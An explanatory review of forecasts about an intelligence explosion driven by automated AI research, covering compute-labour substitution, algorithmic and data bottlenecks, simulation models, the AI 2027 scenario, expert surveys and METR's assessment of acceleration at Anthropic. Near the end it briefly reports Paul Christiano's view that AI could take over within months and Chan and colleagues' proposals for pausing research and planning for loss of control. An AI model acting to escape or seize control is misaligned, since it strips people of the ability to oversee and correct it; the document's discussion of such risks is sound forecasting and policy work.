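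The usual reply is that AI will keep taking over the remaining work. Each time the human share halves, the limit doubles, so progress can continue if the share shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how quickly it must shrink. In this model, AI must both learn to do more kinds of research task and do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. If it doesn't learn new kinds of task, the work left to people limits progress. But if it learns them without doing more work per chip, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of work hardly grows.

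To measure the first kind of improvement, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Judging by the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. If people did 10 per cent of the work, two doublings would leave them with 1.6 per cent. In the central estimate, the human share shrinks about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires.

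The estimated returns for work per chip are 1.07, much closer to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, and work per chip was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

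The result for human work is probably too optimistic. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear goal, and Naam found that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Choosing a research direction may also be hard for reasons unrelated to how long it takes. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work. The model also leaves out the chips that laboratories need for experiments and training.

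### How well labour can replace compute

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output. For research that depends equally on labour and experimental compute, the standard formula is

*R* = [½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *E*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is labour, *E* is experimental compute and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Set all three quantities to 1 today, then raise labour to 100 and leave compute at 1:

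- If σ is 2, the inner exponent is ½, and *R* = (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)² = 5.5², or about 30.
- If σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and *R* = 1 / (½ × 0.01 + ½ × 1), or about 1.98.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 5/6 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
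| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |

The equal weights are an assumption too. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5.

The same formula can describe how well the tasks AI does make up for a shortage of human work. The tenfold limit in the 100-day project assumes an elasticity of zero, meaning that nothing can replace the missing human work. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold when 10 per cent of tasks are left to people.

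The elasticity also changes the condition for an explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work this out for a laboratory that has a fixed number of chips and AI that can do everything its researchers do. In the notation of Jones's equation, the results are:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, as before.
- If σ equals 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. With λ = 0.6 and a weight of one third, it counts as 0.2, and progress fades if β is 0.5.
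- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Economists' estimates for other industries are mostly below 1. If an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing also held for AI research, the research could reach only about five times its present speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that such estimates apply to AI research.

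One reason to doubt the estimated elasticities is that they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Another is that they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Better researchers can design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. The median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best. Forethought also finds the implied limits hard to believe, since an elasticity of 0.7 means that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only five times as fast. This is a judgement about what such researchers could do, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

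A more important reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many trial models of a given quality. AI labour and the number of experiments then both double, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity, and the condition is again that λ is greater than β.

This works only if small experiments remain informative as the leading models grow. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones, better algorithms don't help, because the largest models also need more and more computing power. Forethought points out that the world can run far fewer of these near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. Algorithmic progress has still continued, which is good evidence against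 a strict limit.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 5/6 and 1, and that a shortage of compute would matter little until late in an explosion. But differences in elasticity within this range affect research effort fairly early. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises about 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only about 10-fold at 5/6. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

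### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analysed them in two ways.

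With research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58 per cent rise in compute per employee. At that value, a limited supply of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

When they treated near-frontier experiments as the input, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The results differ so much because the largest models kept growing, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages even as an hour on a chip became cheaper.

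Neither figure is reliable, mainly because companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption weakens the second analysis most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year. The ratio is also highly uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs.

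The first result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. The staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The study is therefore compatible with both sides of the argument. A randomised experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed would be a better test, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest making it cheaper by using AI agents as the labour.

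### Improvements that work only at large scale

Small experiments are also less useful if the best ideas show their value only in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this has been true of the most important ideas.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency in language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements they tested made training only about 8 times as efficient at small scale. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76 times.

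Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time, and the transformer replaced it after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If this trend continues, switching to an early transformer reduced the compute needed about 350-fold at the scale of 2023's models. Developers gained another 3.7-fold from a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data, which also matters more at large scale. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

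The 350-fold figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A small error in the trend would change it a lot. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. But the gap between the designs widened within the experiments, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

Measured algorithmic progress can depend on which older model is used as the baseline, and this complicates estimates of the returns to research. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year and discovers nothing new, but uses more compute each time. Its algorithms would appear to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement when compared with an earlier transformer. Some of the progress that forecasters attribute to research may therefore come from larger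 training runs. This also weakens Forethought's argument that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

If training compute stopped growing, laboratories would lose this source of progress. They would also find it harder to discover an advance like the transformer, which might look unremarkable in a small test. Forethought's later note *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. Returns to research of 1.6 would then fall to 0.8, below the threshold. Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

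Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as academic laboratories already do.

The speed of that kind of progress is uncertain, but one measurement suggests it would be slower than many forecasts assume. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods and data collections from 2019 to 2025 in small models. The combined improvements raised efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, while those forecasts assume a threefold gain. On the logarithmic scale used for returns to research, that is about 40 per cent as fast. The comparison isn't exact, because Patel and Han scored the models on fairly easy tests and used far less compute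 than a laboratory would have, even if the laboratory's compute were fixed.

### Retraining

Forethought's simulation showed that the need to train new models slows the loop but does not necessarily stop it. Training more often would shorten the delay but leave fewer chips for experiments. If final training runs use 10 per cent of research compute, a laboratory that trained models of the same size four times as often would use 40 per cent for them. The share left for experiments would fall from 90 to 60 per cent, a loss of a third. Training runs that needed less compute would offset some of this loss.

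### Running out of data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Patel and Han's experiment supports this for small models. Better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the data improvement came from collecting more web pages and filtering out the bad ones. These gains can't continue indefinitely because the amount of web text is limited.

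Patel and Han caution that better data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from good and bad text alike. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't show. They include a reply from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that automated researchers could do much of this work themselves by training models on different data and comparing the results.

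AI companies have increasingly turned to data from human experts. They pay specialists to demonstrate difficult work, and they build *training environments*, programs in which an AI practises a task and receives a score. Forethought's note on data sees two problems with relying on people for this:

- Once AI is better than the experts, it can't improve by copying them. It has to produce better examples than any that exist.
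- AI understands today's methods partly because people have written millions of articles and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, so the next model may understand its predecessor's discovery poorly.

Forethought responds that AI can make the data. It can think for a long time about one problem and use the result as a training example, or build training environments for tasks that no person has done. This is plausible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. It works less well for research taste, which nobody can check quickly. Forethought accepts that a lack of data on such skills could delay the full automation of AI research.

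Forethought expects that once AI has automated AI research, a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it from accelerating. If successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months to develop, and making data adds 50 per cent to each, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still faster than the last. This argument depends on data adding the same proportion of time to each generation. If it instead multiplied the three times by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, the generations would take 18, 20 and 23 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought gives reasons to expect the proportion to stay constant, but nobody has yet measured how much harder useful data becomes to produce as AI moves further beyond human ability.

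### Using up the easy improvements

AI may also run out of improvements that it is capable of finding. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty modeled this using the comparison with apple-picking. In their model, progress speeds up while AI workers find the easier improvements, then stalls even though many harder ones remain.

A more capable AI can find improvements that a weaker one would miss, so continued progress depends on whether each round of improvements makes the AI capable enough to find the next. Suppose a model finds 20 improvements that each make training 2 per cent more efficient. Together they raise efficiency by 49 per cent, which is worth about 2.6 ECI points by the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. If the improved model can find another 20 improvements of the same size, progress continues, but if it finds only five, the period of rapid progress is nearly over.

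METR's test on NanoGPT fits the first part of this account but can't show how much further a better model would get. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that current AI is especially good at exploiting an existing approach and may be much worse at inventing a new one. If so, the next period of rapid growth would not begin until people, probably working with AI, found another approach.

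### Paying for more compute

Limits on compute would matter less if companies could keep buying more of it. Revenue from better AI already pays for more chips, which are then used to build better AI. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software because it depends on factories, power supplies and customers.

Data-centre capacity is also expensive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information reports that meeting projected demand in 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion, and describes capital as the main bottleneck. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading companies.

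Both could be right over different periods. The world's spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it doubled every year, within seven years it would exceed today's world output of a little over $100 trillion. An individual laboratory has more room to grow, because most AI compute probably goes to uses other than developing and running the leading models. A laboratory that could outbid other buyers of that compute would get more chips even if the world's total stopped growing.

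Companies also have to order compute before they know how much they will need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic bought too little to keep up with demand in early 2026, and that its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Buying too much is more dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that buys $1 trillion of compute a year expecting tenfold growth could go bankrupt if its revenue grew only fivefold. A laboratory may therefore be unable to risk buying enough chips for an intelligence explosion, even if it expects one.

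Electricity supply and local politics also delay data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of current annual world spending on AI infrastructure, so opposition on this scale has slowed construction but not stopped it.

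If compute stopped growing, AI would probably keep improving, but much more slowly at first. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon and more compute for the rest. On that estimate, if only algorithms improved, the horizon would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. The slowdown would be greater if some of those algorithms worked only because training runs kept getting larger, and smaller if AI could speed up the search for better ones.

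## Simulations, scenarios and expert forecasts

Forecasters use simulations to turn rough estimates like these into dates and speeds. A computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a range, calculates how fast AI would then improve, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the share of runs in which progress speeds up by some stated amount. It is no more reliable than the ranges, and forecasters have had to guess several of them.

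### Davidson's simulations

Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind in 2023. He used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the computing power needed to train human-level AI. He then divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much AI would have to improve to go from automating 20 per cent of them to automating all of them. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with Davidson's settings. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

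In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ask how fast an AI company's AI would improve if the company automated all its research but got no more chips. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as that person but thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Three inputs then largely determine what happens next.

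The initial speed-up is less than 900-fold because the chips for experiments stay the same. Five AI researchers thought that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress and extra compute the other half, so the average estimate means software would improve 10 times as fast. When the researchers estimated each source of gains separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

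The returns to research determine whether progress then accelerates. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because better training methods also make AI more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements to already trained models. They then lower it in three steps to 1.2, because compute has stopped growing and the easiest discoveries have already been made. All of these adjustments are judgements, and without the doubling the final figure would be 0.6 and progress would fade after the initial jump. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both acceleration and fading.

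The third input is how much better software can get. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI to automate research will take about 10²⁸ calculations to train, whereas a human brain does about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. AI could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning is also far from ideal, since people see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things and can't copy knowledge directly from one another. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that overcoming these flaws would add another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. After allowing for uncertainty about the brain comparison, they put the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 powers of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They say this involves a fair amount of guesswork and single it out as an especially large uncertainty.

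In the simulation, each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *r* is the returns to research and *p* measures how much adding AI researchers speeds up progress. With the median values, *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, software at first doubles every 11 days instead of every three months, and each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. But *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limit, and progress starts to slow when *r* drops below 1, about a sixth of the way to that limit.

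Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years of progress will. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

They don't rank the inputs by importance, but the result depends largely on the initial speed-up. For software alone to deliver three years of overall progress in one year, it has to improve six times as fast as before. Their range gives a 60 per cent chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold, so the forecast would be almost the same if progress stayed at a constant pace after the initial jump.

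| Amount of AI progress | Chance in the simulation | Chance if software kept its initial speed and had no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out. The feedback loop matters much more over four months, because runs with high returns can make several years of progress in a short period. So the most often quoted figure, 60 per cent, depends mainly on estimates of the initial speed-up, which come largely from small surveys.

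Davidson and Houlden also tried two changes to the model. Adding the time it takes to train new AI models made almost no difference. In a version where AI took over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, but they also assumed higher returns and more room for improvement in that version.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional company that automates its research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Its lead authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Most of the team expected these events later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a team member's post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the futures the team considered plausible.

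Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give the calculation behind the story's speed. They define four milestones and estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without help from AI. They then divide that time by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up the research.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
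|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best AI researcher, but much faster and more cheaply | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
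| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

Four years of human research would take about ten months at 5 times the normal speed and about two months at 25 times. The speed rises during the research, and the simulation gives a median time of about four months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the multiplier of 5 by dividing research into its parts. They suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times as fast, while people still choose the experiments and wait for computers to run them. They based the multiplier of 25 mostly on AI researchers' answers to questions about hypothetical situations. Nobody has experience of the systems behind the last two multipliers, so the ranges are wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval for how long the final step would take with humans doing the research runs from 2.4 years to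 a million years. Their interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

Critics concentrated on the date of the first milestone, the superhuman coder. In one version of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, each doubling of METR's time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, infinitely many take 40 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in under three and a half years whether AI can start with tasks that last an hour or only a second. This is a serious flaw in a forecast meant to extrapolate from what AI can do now. The AI Futures Project reasonably argues that the time horizon must eventually become infinite, since AI will at some point beat people at tasks of every length, but this doesn't establish how sharply the curve bends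 today.

The AI Futures Project also found mistakes in its own model. In December 2025, it released a new one that moved the central date for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated effect of early automation, because the old model had not properly allowed for discoveries getting harder and a bug made it overstate how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. Assuming slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, a limit on experimental compute added about another, and updated data on time horizons accounted for most of the remaining year.

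An explosion is also less likely in the new model. In the old one, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new one, the median ratio is 1.2 when research taste is the only AI ability that improves, although doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of simulations. Lifland's own estimate was a 30 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

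By Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, their model gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median in the original AI 2027 forecast.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), summarising a story in *The Guardian*, reported that the forecasters had pushed back their forecast for superintelligence to around 2034. It quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the scenario a work of fiction, and the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who thought people were starting to realise how much real-world inertia would delay change.

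The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a simpler way to estimate that date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Raising the gain from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028.

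Other plausible inputs change the date considerably. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the upper end of METR's measurements, the date is around May 2029. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as the AI Futures Project calculates from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is around November 2027.

The AI Futures Project got similar dates by extrapolating time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their guesses. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

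The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027. By August the project's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

AI 2027 correctly predicted that automated coding would dominate early 2026. It was wrong that China would by now have merged its AI projects into a national effort, and AI companies' security is probably worse than it predicted. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that AI's effect on research productivity had progressed at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the figure was so low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, and that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

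This record is good evidence that Kokotajlo and Lifland understood the trends of 2025 and 2026. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the scenario's explosion doesn't begin until March 2027.

Opinions shifted again in November 2026, after METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI Futures Project again moved its forecast dates earlier. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote one of the best-known arguments for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz considers some of these reactions excessive. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, lower than the AI Futures Project does, but says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by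 the end of 2028.

### Surveys and interviews

Expert survey results differ partly because the surveys ask about different events. In 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 352 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them, and a 20 per cent chance of explosive global technological progress in the same two years. The researchers answered before large language models existed, so their answers are now mainly of historical interest.

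The wording of a question can greatly change experts' forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every job. An AI that can do every task should be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the phrasing.

In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median AI expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029, compared with 8 per cent for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Neither group has an obvious advantage. The experts know the technology better, but they may have chosen their careers because they expected it to matter.

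Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, which doesn't guarantee acceleration, so it is compatible with the lower numbers in METR's study.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Seventeen researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves.

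The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and an AI safety training programme. Their definition of an intelligence explosion also referred to "exponential growth in AI capabilities". By many measures AI has been growing exponentially for years, so a researcher could accept this definition without expecting growth to accelerate.

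### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent statement of the case for taking an explosion seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Clark also signed it, as did Davidson and Daniel Eth. Because Davidson and Eth's earlier work is part of the evidence, the paper is not an independent check on that work.

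Chan and colleagues first estimate the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models.

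They then estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Using averages from Ho and Whitfill's study, they set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation is more optimistic than it looks, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 0.6 and the same returns to research, a tenfold acceleration would take about three years. The calculation also leaves out limits on compute and data, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates are very uncertain.

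Chan and colleagues discuss most of these problems themselves. They argue only that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence so far, and that its potential consequences justify preparing now. They think AI's contribution to research is still below the level needed for an explosion but is probably approaching it. If time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, AI could do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

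They recommend three priorities for governments:

- Find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies could have to report the kinds of figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish, and independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally.
- Develop ways to slow or limit an explosion. Examples include a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, procedures for pausing particular research in data centres, and tools for checking that countries keep to an agreement.
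- Prepare to adapt, with emergency plans for mass job losses or loss of control over AI, and with safeguards against governments or companies using advanced AI to seize power.

The reporting proposals are the easiest to justify, because the information would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. Powers to slow research are riskier, because, as Chan and colleagues warn, a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favoured.

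### Why experts disagree about the same data

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together researchers from AI companies, academics, officials and forecasters who disagreed about all this. According to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it was. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

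- AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but each improvement takes so much more effort that progress levels off.
- AI does some of the work very fast, and the tasks it can't do hold back the rest.
- AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

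People on both sides can explain evidence that seems to count against their view. At the time of the workshop, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that AI lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected an explosion could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI learns to do more research tasks, those who expect an explosion see a trend towards full automation. Sceptics reply that these tasks had clear instructions and easily checked answers, and that the rest will be much harder.

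Forecasters who accept that an explosion is possible still disagree about what to measure. Davidson and Houlden mostly use data on how efficiently software uses computing power, whereas the AI Futures Project focuses on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Data on one may be of little use in estimating the other. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model a takeoff mattered more at that stage than better estimates of the models' parameters.

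Field and colleagues found that researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched one supposed limit after another disappear. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to the companies' need to impress investors. Both explanations are plausible, and people who expect an intelligence explosion are also more likely to join an AI company.

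Some observations would still help settle the argument. If AI takes over more tasks but companies keep finding new work that only people can do, the fourth picture becomes more convincing. If people's contribution shrinks and progress speeds up faster than spending on chips, the first picture does. But Toner and colleagues expect AI to master coding and routine experiments before it can choose research directions, so the most informative evidence may appear only shortly before full automation.

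## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

Until late 2026, outsiders depended mainly on AI companies' own statements for evidence about the pace of their research. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI.

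### What METR measured

METR's team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staffing, records of how efficiently it had trained past models, and employee surveys. The team also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

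The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Steady exponential progress is a straight line on this kind of index, so the faster rise means that progress exceeded its earlier exponential trend.

The team also made an overall judgement, drawing on evidence the public can't see. Most members think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They had not expected a substantial acceleration, because diminishing returns and the dependence on training compute should have made one hard to achieve. So they probably didn't just read ambiguous evidence as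 confirming what they already believed.

### How solid the 1.9 is

METR's estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change of pace.

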